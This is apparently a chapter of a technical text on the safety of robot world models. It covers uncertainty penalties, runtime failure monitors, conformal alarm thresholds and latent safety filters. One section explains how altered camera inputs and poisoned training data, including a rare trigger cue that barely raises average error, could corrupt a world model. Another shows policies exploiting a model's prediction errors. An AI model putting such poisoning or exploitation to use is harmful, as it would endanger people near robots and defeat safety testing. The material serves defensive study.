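A common defence is to subtract a penalty where the model is uncertain:

adjusted reward = predicted reward − λu

Here u is the estimated uncertainty and λ sets the penalty's strength. *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* (Parmar, 2026) describes two methods that apply this idea to learning from recorded data. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward, while MOReL divides situations into known and unknown and penalises the policy for entering the unknown ones.

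The cost is that the policy may avoid good actions merely because they are rare in the data. Suppose the recordings contain many tugs, few twists and no sideways swipes:

| Action | Real success | Predicted success | Uncertainty u | Adjusted, λ = 0.5 | Adjusted, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tug | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.575 | 0.55 |
| Twist | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.625 | 0.45 |
| Swipe | 0 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

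With λ = 0.5, the policy still chooses the swipe, which never works. With λ = 1, it chooses the tug, which succeeds three-quarters as often as the twist. No value of λ makes it choose the twist. Collecting more data on twists would solve the problem by lowering the uncertainty about them, but a team that can only use old recordings cannot do this.

A penalty also depends on the uncertainty estimate. If the model were confidently wrong about the swipe, u would be close to zero and the penalty would have almost no effect. Ha and Schmidhuber similarly thought that earlier models with uncertainty estimates reduced exploitation but did not fully solve it. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends combining caution about uncertain predictions with suitable rollout lengths, new real data and independent physical tests.

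### Tampered inputs and training data

An attacker who slightly alters a camera image may cause the encoder to produce the wrong latent state. An ordinary image classifier may produce only one wrong label as a result, but a world model bases its next prediction on the wrong state, and its memory can preserve the error even after the camera image returns to normal.

Apart from the model's own errors, the Lipschitz constant L limits an initial disturbance d to Lᵏd after k steps. After thirty steps, a one-millimetre disturbance is at most about 17 millimetres if L = 1.1 and about 0.04 millimetres if L = 0.9.

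Parmar measured this effect in a small proof of concept. An attack on a recurrent world model had an amplification ratio of 2.26, where a ratio above 1 means that the disturbance grew. For a model with random latent states, the ratio was 0.65. Further training on attacked inputs reduced the first model's ratio by 59.5%, to about 0.9. Parmar also confirmed that the attack changed the actions of an agent using a trained DreamerV3 model, but this is much weaker evidence than a fall in return or a crash. The ratios come from particular models and one attack, so they do not show that randomness protects world models in general.

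Poisoned training data changes the model itself. If an attacker adds recordings with false outcomes, the model may learn a wrong effect for an action and repeat it in every rollout that uses that action. Held-out recordings from the same source may contain the same false outcomes, which would make the poisoned model appear accurate. The attacker may also make the error occur only when a rare cue is present. If the cue appears in one test clip in 10,000 and makes the error there 100 times as large, the average error rises by only about 1%. Parmar discusses poisoning as a threat but tests only altered inputs, so the experiment does not show how much poisoning would distort a rollout.

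The result of an attack test depends on what the attacker knows and can access. Parmar distinguishes attackers who know the model's weights, those who can only query it or alter its inputs, insiders who can change the training process, and outsiders who can plant data in public sources. A model that withstands altered camera images may still be vulnerable to an insider. The Stanford article adds that an attacker could corrupt the simulation used for certification. A dangerous policy might then pass its tests.

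### When the search finds nothing

Random testing can give an upper bound on the probability of an error. If 300 independent trials drawn from the conditions of actual use produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 1%, because a model that fails 1% of the time would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

A stress test that finds no error gives no such limit on the error's probability, because the tester does not draw the cases at random from actual use. A shift test covers only the conditions someone chose to vary, and an attack test covers only the methods the tester tried. An optimiser may get stuck before it reaches an exploit that a different optimiser would find. A real attacker who knows of a weakness can trigger it every time, so its past frequency is a poor guide to the risk of attack.

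A stress test can reveal an error without showing how likely it is. The Veo safety trials found real hazards in generated scenes, but the testers had chosen those scenes for their danger. To estimate how often such a hazard would cause harm, a tester would also need to know how often similar scenes occur in use.

Negative results can also go out of date. Retraining may remove the sideways swipe but create another exploit, so the search has to be repeated on the retrained model. If the stress test is public and never changes, developers may fix only the errors it reveals. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend keeping some tasks and policies hidden until the final evaluation.

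## Detecting prediction failures at run time

A runtime monitor looks for prediction errors while the robot works, because a worn gripper or wet fruit may cause errors that did not appear in earlier stress tests. One common method measures surprise, the difference between the predicted observation and the real one, and raises an alarm when it is unusually large. If the apple picker's model predicts an apple between the fingers but the camera shows it on the ground, the monitor can stop the arm before it carries an empty gripper to the crate.

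IntPhys 2 uses prediction error to test a model on videos of physically impossible events. A runtime monitor uses it to detect that something has changed, on the assumption that the model predicts normal operation well. A large error raises an alarm, but this doesn't show whether the fault lies in the policy, the camera, the gripper or the model itself.

Some prediction errors are normal. Wind moves an apple in ways that no model can predict, so a good score takes the expected noise into account. If the model predicts position μ with standard deviation σ, and the apple turns up at x, a simple score is

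surprise = (x − μ)²/σ²

A 3 cm error scores 1 on a windy day, when σ is 3 cm, and 9 in still air, when σ is 1 cm.

### Uncertainty before the outcome

A robot can measure surprise only after it has acted, but it can estimate uncertainty beforehand and use the estimate to reject a plan. Uncertainty is called aleatoric when it comes from noise in the world and epistemic when it comes from gaps in what the model has learned.

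To separate them, engineers often train an ensemble, which is a group of networks that differ in their random starting weights and sometimes in their training data. If M networks predict means μᵢ and standard deviations σᵢ, and μ̄ is the average of the means, the variance of their combined prediction is

(1/M) Σ σᵢ² + (1/M) Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)²

The first sum estimates the noise. The second measures how much the networks disagree, which should be large where they had little data to learn from. For three networks that predict an apple's position:

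| | Predicted means, cm | σ of each, cm | Noise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry apple in wind | 10, 10, 10 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Wet apple in still air | 4, 10, 16 | 1 | 1 | 24 |

Training on more wet apples would reduce the disagreement, but not the variation caused by the wind. A single network can also learn to output σ, based on the noise in its training data. Its σ often rises on unfamiliar inputs too, but training doesn't guarantee this.

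Disagreement fails when all the networks are wrong in the same way. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested three predictors for DINO-WM, a latent world model built on a frozen image encoder. The task was Push-T, a simulation in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. They changed the physics partway through 200 rollouts and compared each one with an identical rollout without the change:

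| Change | Error in position | Surprise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 2.08 | × 0.77 |
| More friction | × 1.45 | × 1.30 | × 1.07 |
| Sudden shove of the block | × 11.2 | × 5.08 | × 1.00 |

On the slippery floor, the networks' predictions became much less accurate but differed less from one another. An alarm based on this disagreement, with a 5% false-alarm rate, flagged only 2% of these rollouts. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

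Khan and Šiljak attribute this to the networks using the pusher's velocity, which the networks receive directly, and ignoring how the block responded to earlier pushes. A change in friction would show up in that response. More networks of the same design would probably ignore it too. The three networks were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the original model, but the released DINO-WM model also ignored the block's response.

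Disagreement between the networks is a better indicator of prediction error close to the training data. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), the rank correlation between disagreement and prediction error was 0.678 when a task policy chose the actions and 0.027 when the actions were random. Disagreement also becomes less reliable over long rollouts. In *Biased Dreams* (2026), Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues studied the kind of recurrent latent model that Dreamer uses, and found that rollouts starting in unfamiliar states tended to move towards familiar ones. Disagreement was then low even as the predictions moved further from reality. A surprise monitor avoids this problem by starting each prediction from recent camera images.

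### Setting the alarm threshold

Each of these scores needs a threshold. Suppose an engineer sets the threshold so that 5% of normal time steps exceed it. If the steps were independent, a normal episode of thirty steps would trigger at least one false alarm 79% of the time (1 − 0.95³⁰). The engineer should therefore record the highest score in each normal episode and use those scores to set the threshold.

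Conformal prediction gives the rule. With n normal calibration episodes and an allowed false-alarm rate α, sort the maxima from smallest to largest and use the one at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For 99 episodes and α = 5%, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest maximum. The reason is a matter of counting. If a new normal episode comes from the same source as the other 99, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It exceeds the threshold only in the top five places, which gives a 5% chance of a false alarm.

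With 19 calibration episodes, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is the largest of the episode maxima. With fewer than 19, none of the maxima is high enough to guarantee that rate. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so for one particular set of 99 episodes, the true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 10%.

The rule does not guarantee that the monitor detects failures. A monitor that scored episodes at random would also have a 5% false-alarm rate and would catch 5% of failures.

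The necessary assumption is exchangeability, which means that swapping new normal episodes with calibration episodes would not change their joint probability. Consecutive steps within an episode may depend on one another, because each episode contributes only its maximum score. But the assumption fails if the robot moves to another orchard, the gripper wears, a camera drifts or engineers update the policy. Longer rows of trees could also break it, because a longer episode has more chances to produce a high score. Engineers can recalibrate on recent episodes, but an unnoticed failure in the calibration set may raise the threshold and cause the monitor to miss similar failures later.

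### A two-armed robot that drops cables

In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for a two-armed robot that handles cables in a data centre. A technician steered the robot from more than 7,000 miles away. Most of the failures were dropped cables.

Ward and colleagues trained a small world model on normal runs only, so they didn't have to define or collect failures for training. The model runs on the latent states of NVIDIA's pretrained Cosmos video encoder and has fewer than 600,000 trainable parameters. It takes recent gripper-camera images, joint measurements and commands, and predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the next latent state. The uncertainty score is the average of these standard deviations. For comparison, they also tested the model's prediction error and several methods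 without a world model.

They used 83 normal runs for training and validation, and split another 14 between calibration and testing in 32 random ways. The test also included nine failures. With an allowed false-alarm rate of 15%, the results were:

| Score | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| World model's uncertainty | 95.1% | 12.1% |
| World model's prediction error | 87.5% | 11.7% |
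| logpZO, a learned density of normal states | 91.3% | 13.2% |
| Distance to the nearest normal example | 55.2% | 19.3% |
| Image reconstruction error | 45.8% | 19.4% |
| Distance to the nearest cluster | 34.4% | 33.1% |
| Jerkiness of motion | 25.3% | 35.3% |
| Random scores | 25.7% | 44.7% |

The world model's lead over logpZO is 3.8 points, or about a third of one episode out of nine. The top three methods did far better than the rest, which is a stronger result. logpZO needed about twenty times as many trainable parameters as the world model. The methods using the world model were the slowest, but all the methods could produce more than nine scores per second, which was fast enough for this robot.

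The calibration is less convincing. With seven calibration episodes, the method cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below 12.5%. Random scores should also have caused false alarms in about 15% of normal runs, the set limit, but they caused them in 45%. Ward and colleagues attribute such mismatches to the small number of normal runs. They acknowledge that their method violates the exchangeability assumption but argue that the calibration works in practice.

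In one failed run, the uncertainty score rose sharply before the robot dropped the cable. It also rose during harmless attempts to grab the cable, which were rare in the training data. The score returned to normal after the cable had fallen out of view, so an operator checking only the current score would then have seen no sign of the failure. A monitor like this therefore needs to keep its alarm on until someone clears it.

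A larger study of surgical robots reached a nearly opposite conclusion about which score to use. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, tested several scores from one world model on 320 failed and 80 successful episodes. With the camera on the robot's wrist, they found:

| Score | Failures detected | False alarms |
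|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty before the outcome | 4.1% | 0% |
| Distance from a single prediction | 19.7% | 7.5% |
| Fit of the outcome to the predicted distribution | 95.6% | 2.5% |

The best score uses a model that turns random noise into plausible outcomes. The monitor runs this model backwards from the observed outcome and checks whether the recovered noise is typical, so it can accept several valid outcomes and still reject an abnormal one. The uncertainty score doesn't use the observed outcome, so it can miss a robot dropping a needle after a normal approach if the model was quite certain beforehand.

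Huang and colleagues did not test the cable monitor exactly, because they measured uncertainty by the spread of 16 sampled predictions, whereas the cable model outputs standard deviations directly. Their best score detected 95.6% of failures from the wrist camera but only 46.2% from a fixed camera. Without the robot's commands as input, wrist-camera detection fell to 83.4%.

### Monitors without a world model

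A monitor may not need to predict anything. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) tracks the centre of each object and compares two ways of scoring the objects' motion. GnnT uses a learned model to predict the objects' next 15 positions and measures the error. TPC, which has no model to train, measures how far each object's path is from the nearest path in successful demonstrations, and whether the objects move together as they did in those demonstrations.

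They tested both on four tasks from the public BotFails benchmark and two of their own. The table gives the share of time steps flagged, not the share of episodes:

| | Failure steps flagged | Normal steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GnnT, BotFails | 32.5% | 6.3% |
| TPC, BotFails | 79.9% | 12.2% |
| GnnT, new tasks | 69.1% | 10.2% |
| TPC, new tasks | 75.2% | 9.3% |

TPC also did better on measures that don't depend on a threshold, and it took 7 milliseconds per frame while GnnT took 20. Prediction came closest to being worthwhile on the task of sorting waste on a moving belt, where objects never start in exactly the same place. There GnnT flagged slightly more of the failure steps than TPC, but it also wrongly flagged more of the normal ones.

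These false-alarm rates are not comparable to the cable robot's, although the numbers are similar, because they are averages over settings that allow 80–95% of normal episodes to trigger at least one alarm, too many for use in an orchard. Rolland and colleagues also omit the "+ 1" in the conformal rule. With 20 calibration episodes and α = 5%, this makes the threshold the 19th smallest maximum instead of the 20th, and doubles the expected false-alarm rate from 1 in 21 to 2 in 21. They therefore describe their stated rates as approximate.

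In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) detect failures from the policy's internal signals instead of the scene. They trained a small recurrent network to score each moment for signs of failure, using successful and failed episodes labeled only by final outcome. Training pushes the highest score in a failed episode above the highest in a successful one. It also finds the sharpest rise within each failed episode and pushes the scores after it above those before it. The network can thus learn roughly when a failure begins without a label for that moment.

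Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raised no alarm. In the LIBERO simulator, Hide-and-Seek had a balanced accuracy of 85.2% on familiar tasks and 83.4% on new ones with the policy OpenVLA, and 88.5% and 89.2% with another policy, π0. Hide-and-Seek took a millisecond per step, whereas a vision-language model took 2.3 seconds and was less accurate. On average, correct alarms came before the failure began, by 2–8% of the episode's length. GPT-5.2 marked when each failure began, and people agreed with its choice in 91% of their ratings.

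Hide-and-Seek needs examples of failure and access to the policy's internals, neither of which the cable monitor needs. Hide-and-Seek's thresholds for new tasks are based on successes on familiar tasks, so exchangeability holds only approximately, as Park and colleagues acknowledge.

A world model can also supply the inputs for a detector trained on outcomes. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses latent states predicted by a version of V-JEPA 2. On simulated household tasks averaging 8,557 steps, its detector had a balanced accuracy of 78%, compared with 64% for the best alternative. Both figures are somewhat inflated because the paper reports each method's result at the allowed false-alarm rate that worked best for it. The paper does not compare Foresight with Hide-and-Seek, so it remains unclear whether the world model's predictions add any useful information to the policy's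 own signals.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose the apple picker runs 1,000 episodes and fails in 2% of them. Its monitor detects 80% of failures and has a false-alarm rate of 5%:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 20 failures | 16 | 4 |
| 980 normal episodes | 49 | 931 |

Only 16 of the 65 alarms are true, or about 25%. In general, if a share p of episodes fail, and the monitor has detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, the share of alarms that are true is

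pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 16/980, or about 1.6%, for half the alarms to be true. A conformal guarantee at that level requires at least 61 normal calibration episodes.

Alarms look more reliable in tests that include many failures than they would be where failures are rare. Huang and colleagues tested four failed episodes for every successful one, so 306 of the 308 alarms from their best score were true. If only 2% of episodes failed, the same detection and false-alarm rates would make about 44% of alarms true. For the cable robot's uncertainty score, about 14% would be true. That many false alarms might be acceptable if an alarm only makes the arm pause for a second, but not if it calls a technician.

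### What surprise misses

A model can be confident in a wrong prediction, and surprise can't reveal the error until the outcome is observed. In the surgical study, the best score raised an alarm an average of 0.98 seconds after a failure began. That may be soon enough to recover a dropped needle but too late to prevent a cut. Surprise can also miss an error completely when the monitor compares latent states. For example, if the encoder leaves the stem out of the latent state, the prediction appears correct even when the stem has unexpectedly snapped.

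Slow drift is hard to detect because each prediction starts from the latest real images. Suppose the model's normal error is 1 mm per step, and an apple slips through the fingers by an extra 0.2 mm per step. No single step looks unusual, but after 100 steps the apple has slipped 20 mm. Adding up the signed errors would help, because independent errors of 1 mm typically add up to only about 10 mm over 100 steps. Comparing observations with predictions made further ahead can also help. Huang and colleagues found that very short prediction horizons limited detection.

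A failure can also seem normal once it is part of the history that the model receives. If that history shows an apple on the ground, the model correctly predicts that the apple will stay there. A robot that has stopped making progress may be even easier to predict. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes policies whose constant outputs leave the robot stalled or drifting away from its task. A monitor that checks only for erratic behaviour would miss these failures.

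A monitor that only measures surprise can miss some harm, because a robot can pick up the wrong object or put the right one in the wrong place with ordinary movements. If the training runs include apples that the gripper bruised without anyone noticing, the model learns to predict the same squeeze, and the monitor doesn't flag it. To stop the arm before it causes such harm, the monitor must also forecast danger.

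Conversely, many surprising events are harmless. Ward and colleagues also tested their monitor on Push-T. Its uncertainty generally rose both when they reduced the friction and when they changed the block's colour from blue to orange or green. They counted both kinds of change as failures the monitor should detect. A grower would want an alarm when the gripper starts to slip, but probably not when the robot reaches a row of green apples.

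## Predicting unsafe outcomes at run time

To forecast danger, a monitor encodes the latest camera images at each step, rolls a world model forward and estimates the probability of a safety violation, such as the arm hitting a person, within a set time. If the probability is too high, the robot stops, slows down or hands control to a person or a backup controller. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, define the risk as

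risk = P(violation within the next h steps | observations so far)

The horizon h has to be longer than the robot's stopping time, but prediction errors grow with the horizon, so earlier warnings tend to be less reliable.

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a pause delays the apple picker by 10 seconds, and a broken branch is as bad as losing 1,000 seconds of work. If pausing always prevents the break, it is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 10/1,000, or 1%. This rule needs accurate probabilities, because the arm will carry on if the monitor estimates the risk at 0.5% when it is really 5%.

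A single estimate can also obscure large differences between possible outcomes. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car at a junction that can safely turn left or right but would break a safety rule by going straight. A single interval for the car's safety margin would have to stretch from clearly safe to clearly unsafe, making it uninformative. The paper's monitor generates many possible trajectories, sorts them by manoeuvre and calibrates a separate interval for each manoeuvre. This requires calibration examples of every manoeuvre, including rare ones.

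### Forecasting the chance of being safe

In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) tested monitors on three systems: a simulated racing car that should stay on the track, a simulated cart that should keep a pole within 6 degrees of upright, and a small physical car that should stay in its lane. In their main design, an encoder compresses recent images, a forecaster predicts latent states up to k frames ahead, an evaluator judges whether the predicted state is safe, and a calibrator turns the evaluator's score into a probability. They also trained direct predictors, which judge future safety from recent images without forecasting anything in between.

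The table compares the forecasting design that performed best on the racing car with a direct image network. The F1 score combines the share of "safe" verdicts that are correct with the share of safe cases the monitor identifies.

| Frames ahead | 60 | 120 | 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, forecasting | 94.6 | 89.4 | 79.0 |
| F1, direct | 88.0 | 79.5 | 73.8 |
| Unsafe cases judged safe, forecasting | 18% | 27% | 36% |
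| Unsafe cases judged safe, direct | 27% | 39% | 54% |

Mao and colleagues conclude that forecasting works better than direct prediction over long horizons, but at 180 frames three of the four forecasting designs had lower F1 scores than every direct predictor. The rates of missed danger support their conclusion more strongly. At the same horizon, the forecasting designs classified 34–36% of unsafe cases as safe, compared with 43–54% for the direct predictors. Even a miss rate of 34% is high for a safety monitor.

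Each label records whether the car is safe at frame k, regardless of whether it was safe earlier. A car that leaves the track at frame 60 and returns by frame 120 is therefore labeled safe at frame 120. To estimate the risk over a whole period, a monitor would also have to check the frames in between.

Calibration declined less than accuracy on the racing car. After correction, the best forecaster's predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by at most 0.3 percentage points on average at all three horizons. On the physical car, the gap grew from 0.4 points at 30 frames to 7.4 at 60 and 14.6 at 90. Good calibration is not enough on its own, because if 2% of situations are unsafe, a monitor that always predicts a 2% risk is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish dangerous situations from safe ones.

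The paper's guarantee is a bound on calibration error, the gap between the average predicted probability of safety and the share of cases that were safe. The method groups cases with similar predictions and uses conformal prediction to compute a bound for each group. On the racing car, the average bound was about 9 points. With a bound of that size, if a group's average prediction is 90%, between 81% and 99% of its cases should be safe, but the bound doesn't identify which ones. The theorem covers only fresh random samples from the same validation data. For new runs, the evidence is a test in which the bounds held in 96–99% of cases, and those runs came from the same conditions.

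Long forecasts also produce distorted images that the evaluator may misread. On 500 strongly distorted racing-car forecasts, the image evaluator labeled 53% of unsafe cases as safe, compared with 0.4% on normal images. Mao and colleagues reduced the 53% to 7% by adjusting the evaluator at run time until it gave consistent answers for several altered copies of each image. This adjustment corrects for faults in the forecast images but does not prepare the monitor for a new kind of road.

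### Risk of a planned action

The same apple may be safe if the arm moves slowly but unsafe if the arm swings. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two scores. A detector rates the current camera images for signs of failure. A predictor uses the next few actions the policy proposes to forecast how the detector's internal representation will change, then rates the result. The monitor raises an alarm if either score passes its threshold.

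The table shows one training run on LIBERO-10, with each threshold set for a false-alarm rate of about 15%:

| Alarm from | OpenVLA: failures detected, of 75 | OpenVLA: false alarms, of 75 | π0: failures detected, of 60 | π0: false alarms, of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 45 | 14 | 47 | 2 |
| Predictor | 58 | 13 | 42 | 2 |
| Either | 62 | 21 | 51 | 3 |
| Both | 41 | 6 | 38 | 1 |

Accepting an alarm from either score detects the most failures, but it can double the false-alarm rate. With OpenVLA, the combined monitor missed 17% of failures and interrupted 28% of successful episodes.

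Correct alarms preceded the start of the failure by an average of 8.1% of the episode with OpenVLA and 4.5% with π0. Failed episodes last 535 steps, so these leads are about 43 and 24 steps. The leads are approximate because a vision-language model estimated when each failure began. The averages exclude missed failures.

Most of the lead time cannot come from forecasting, because the predictor's horizon is only 1 step with OpenVLA and 10 with π0. It more likely comes from the training target, which rises steadily from 0 at the start of a failed episode to 1 at the end. This target helps the monitor learn early signs of failure, but it also means that the scores are not probabilities of failure within a set time.

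The evidence is mixed on whether the proposed actions help. On a measure that rewards early detection and penalises false alarms, the predictor scored 0.683 with OpenVLA. Substituting actions from another episode of the same task lowered the score to 0.618, so the predictor does use the proposed actions. But the detector alone, which does not take actions as input, scored 0.671, just 0.012 below the predictor.

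Liu and colleagues also ran the monitor on a real robot, where its balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking up cubes. They recorded the alarms but did not let them change the robot's behaviour, so the experiment does not show how many failures stopping the robot would have prevented.

### A warning for test pilots

A person taking over control needs enough warning to act. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) simulated a manoeuvre in which a pilot pushes the rudder one way for a second and then the other. The aircraft's exact handling is unknown, and a flight becomes unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g. The monitor should warn the pilot 0.25 seconds before that.

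A linear model predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead from its last three measurements. The monitor then compares the prediction y with predictions from earlier simulated flights:

score = (distance from y to the nearest unsafe case)² − (distance from y to the nearest safe case)²

A low score triggers the warning. Here, conformal prediction sets the threshold from unsafe flights, so it limits the rate of missed warnings instead of false alarms. With 50 unsafe flights, the lowest miss rate it can guarantee is 1/51, or about 2%.

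Across ten sets of training flights, each tested on 500 more flights, the miss rate stayed within the bound. But a simpler score, the predicted sideways acceleration, raised fewer false alarms. The same rule applied to the current acceleration did worse, so prediction helped. The nearest-neighbour comparison was unnecessary for this limit, which engineers could write down, but Feldman and colleagues designed it for limits that are harder to specify. A quarter of a second is also about how long a person takes to react to a simple signal, which leaves the aircraft little time to respond.

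### States from which failure is unavoidable

A forecast of the policy's current plan shows whether that plan fails, but not whether the robot could still avoid failure by doing something else. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduced latent safety filters, which use a world model to compute whether failure is still avoidable.

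A classifier first gives each latent state z a margin ℓ(z), which is negative if the state is already a failure. The filter then learns a value V for each state:

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over actions of V(next state)}

The maximum assumes that the robot takes its safest action, and the minimum preserves the worst moment along the way. If V is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does. Suppose the apple picker is carrying a full crate:

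| Crate | Margin ℓ | Possible next states | Value V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 1 | Level, tilted | 1 |
| Tilted | 0.5 | Level, tipping | 0.5 |
| Tipping | 0.2 | Spilled | −1 |
| Spilled | −1 | Spilled | −1 |

The tipping crate already has a value of −1, even though no apple has fallen out, so the filter has to act earlier, while the crate is only tilted. It predicts the next state under the policy's proposed action and allows the action if that state's value is above a small threshold. Otherwise, it uses the highest-value action instead, which levels the crate.

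Latent states in practice have hundreds of dimensions or more, too many to compute V exactly, so the filter learns V by reinforcement learning on predicted rollouts. In a simulated driving problem simple enough to solve exactly, a filter working from images kept the car safe for 240 of 250 starting states where this was possible. In another simulation, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. The filter reduced the share of trials with a fallen block from 36% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%.

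Nakamura and colleagues tested the filter on a real robot arm, using a policy they had deliberately trained to lift an open bag of Skittles by the wrong end. The policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 trials without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were of a single sweet. The filter did not hinder a better policy. It also worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but did not prevent spills from two kinds of stiffer M&M's bag. They suggest that the encoder encoded the M&M's bags as similar to the Skittles bags, but the dynamics model had not learned how they move.

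According to *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), training the margin as a safe-or-unsafe classifier leaves these filters unable to compare the safety of different actions until the last moment. They then have to intervene abruptly instead of slowing the arm early.

### Treating unfamiliar predictions as unsafe

A latent safety filter looks for an escape in a world model's predictions, so it can find one that does not exist in reality. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) used a world model trained without examples of a car entering one of two forbidden areas. When they simulated a car driving into that area, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place, and the filter would have allowed the move.

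Their version, UNISafe, also counts a predicted step as a failure if an ensemble disagrees too much about it. With u for the disagreement, ε for the conformal threshold and κ for a positive scaling factor, the new margin is

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

The filter then steers the robot away from known failures and from situations that the model cannot predict. Seo and colleagues tested it in 1,000 simulated attempts to pull the middle block from a stack of three:

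| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Filter active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe without separating out noise | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe prevented a third of the failures that remained under the ordinary filter, but it intervened about five times as much. The version in the last row had the fewest failures, partly because it often kept the robot from finishing.

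The conformal guarantee limits how often UNISafe flags familiar situations, not how many accidents occur. The method also depends on the networks' predictions disagreeing when they are wrong, but in Khan and Šiljak's work, the predictions agreed closely even when they were wrong about a slippery floor.

### Hazards a camera does not show

Some dangers are not visible to an ordinary colour camera. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot held a pan of wax on a hotplate, and a safety filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. The filter failed in 17 of 20 trials with only a colour camera, but succeeded in all 20 with an added infrared camera.

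They call this an estimation gap, because the images do not show whether the wax is currently too hot. A prediction gap arises when the camera can see a failure but not its cause. In a second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might be empty or full of rice, so the camera could see spilled rice but not what was in the bottle. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model put the probability of a spill below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. With a touch sensor on the gripper, this happened for only one such sequence.

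To find estimation gaps before deployment, Kim and colleagues train a linear probe to predict the safety label Y from the encoded observation X, then estimate

I(Y; X) / H(Y)

which is the share of the uncertainty about safety that the observation removes. For wax, it was 0.22 with the colour camera and 0.80 with infrared. The colour probe's ordinary accuracy was 87%, which looks respectable only because most of the examples were safe. For rice, the colour camera scored 0.96, since it can see a spill once it happens. Finding the prediction gap took a second test, which rolls the model forward and compares its predicted failures with the real ones.

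For the wax, they train the model with infrared images but run it with the colour camera alone. The model can then learn visible signs of heat, such as melting, though it still can't measure a temperature that leaves no visible sign. For the rice, they adjust the threshold to allow for the model's poor predictions. Both remedies made the robot safer and more cautious.

### When the planner and the monitor share a model

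Suppose the apple picker's world model leaves out a thin irrigation hose. The planner chooses a path through the hose, and a monitor that uses the same model predicts no collision. If the planner chooses a dangerous path in 1% of episodes and the monitor independently misses 10% of those paths, 0.1% of episodes end in an accident. If both errors have the same cause, as many as 1% could.

Planning can increase the share of dangerous paths that a monitor misses, because the search favours paths whose dangers the model fails to predict. That share may therefore be much higher than it was in tests on ordinary paths.

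ReAP's two scores share an encoder and a final scoring layer, and its results suggest that this overlap can lead them to miss the same failures. With OpenVLA, the detector missed 30 of 75 failures and the predictor missed 17. If the misses were independent, about 7 failures would have been missed by both, but 13 were. With π0, the expected number of shared misses was about 4 and the actual number was 9. Shared parts may not explain the whole excess, because some failures may be hard for any monitor to detect.

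A separate sensor is the most direct remedy when the missing information is physical. An infrared camera, for example, can detect that wax is hot even if the colour images don't show it. But each sensor costs money, needs its own calibration and covers only certain hazards, so an infrared camera will not show whether a bottle is full.

An independent model can help when the sensors are adequate. Skurka and colleagues learn a monitor from simulation runs as an explicit list of states, with a range for the probability of each transition. The monitor uses the riskiest probabilities within those ranges, so it errs towards caution as long as the true values lie inside them. Engineers have to define the states and possible transitions in advance, which is hard for an orchard. Two models trained on the same recordings may have the same gaps, and models built separately can conflict. Zou (2026) warns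 in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that planners, monitors and safety cases may each use different assumptions about uncertainty and acceptable risk.

Simple rules, such as a limit on gripping force or a zone the arm may not enter, are easy to check and do not depend on a learned model. However, they often stop harmless movements and cover only dangers that someone can specify. The right fallback action depends on the task. Stopping is usually safe for an apple picker, but a robot that stops with a pan of wax on a hotplate will burn the wax, and an aircraft cannot stop in the air.

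### Testing the monitor itself

A tester should first run the monitor without letting it intervene, as Liu and colleagues did. If the monitor stops the arm and no accident follows, the tester can't tell whether one would have happened otherwise. Dangerous trials should use a simulator or harmless stand-ins, such as a foam dummy in place of a person. A second test, with interventions switched on, should then measure whether they reduce harm, since a correct alarm doesn't prevent harm if the fallback fails.

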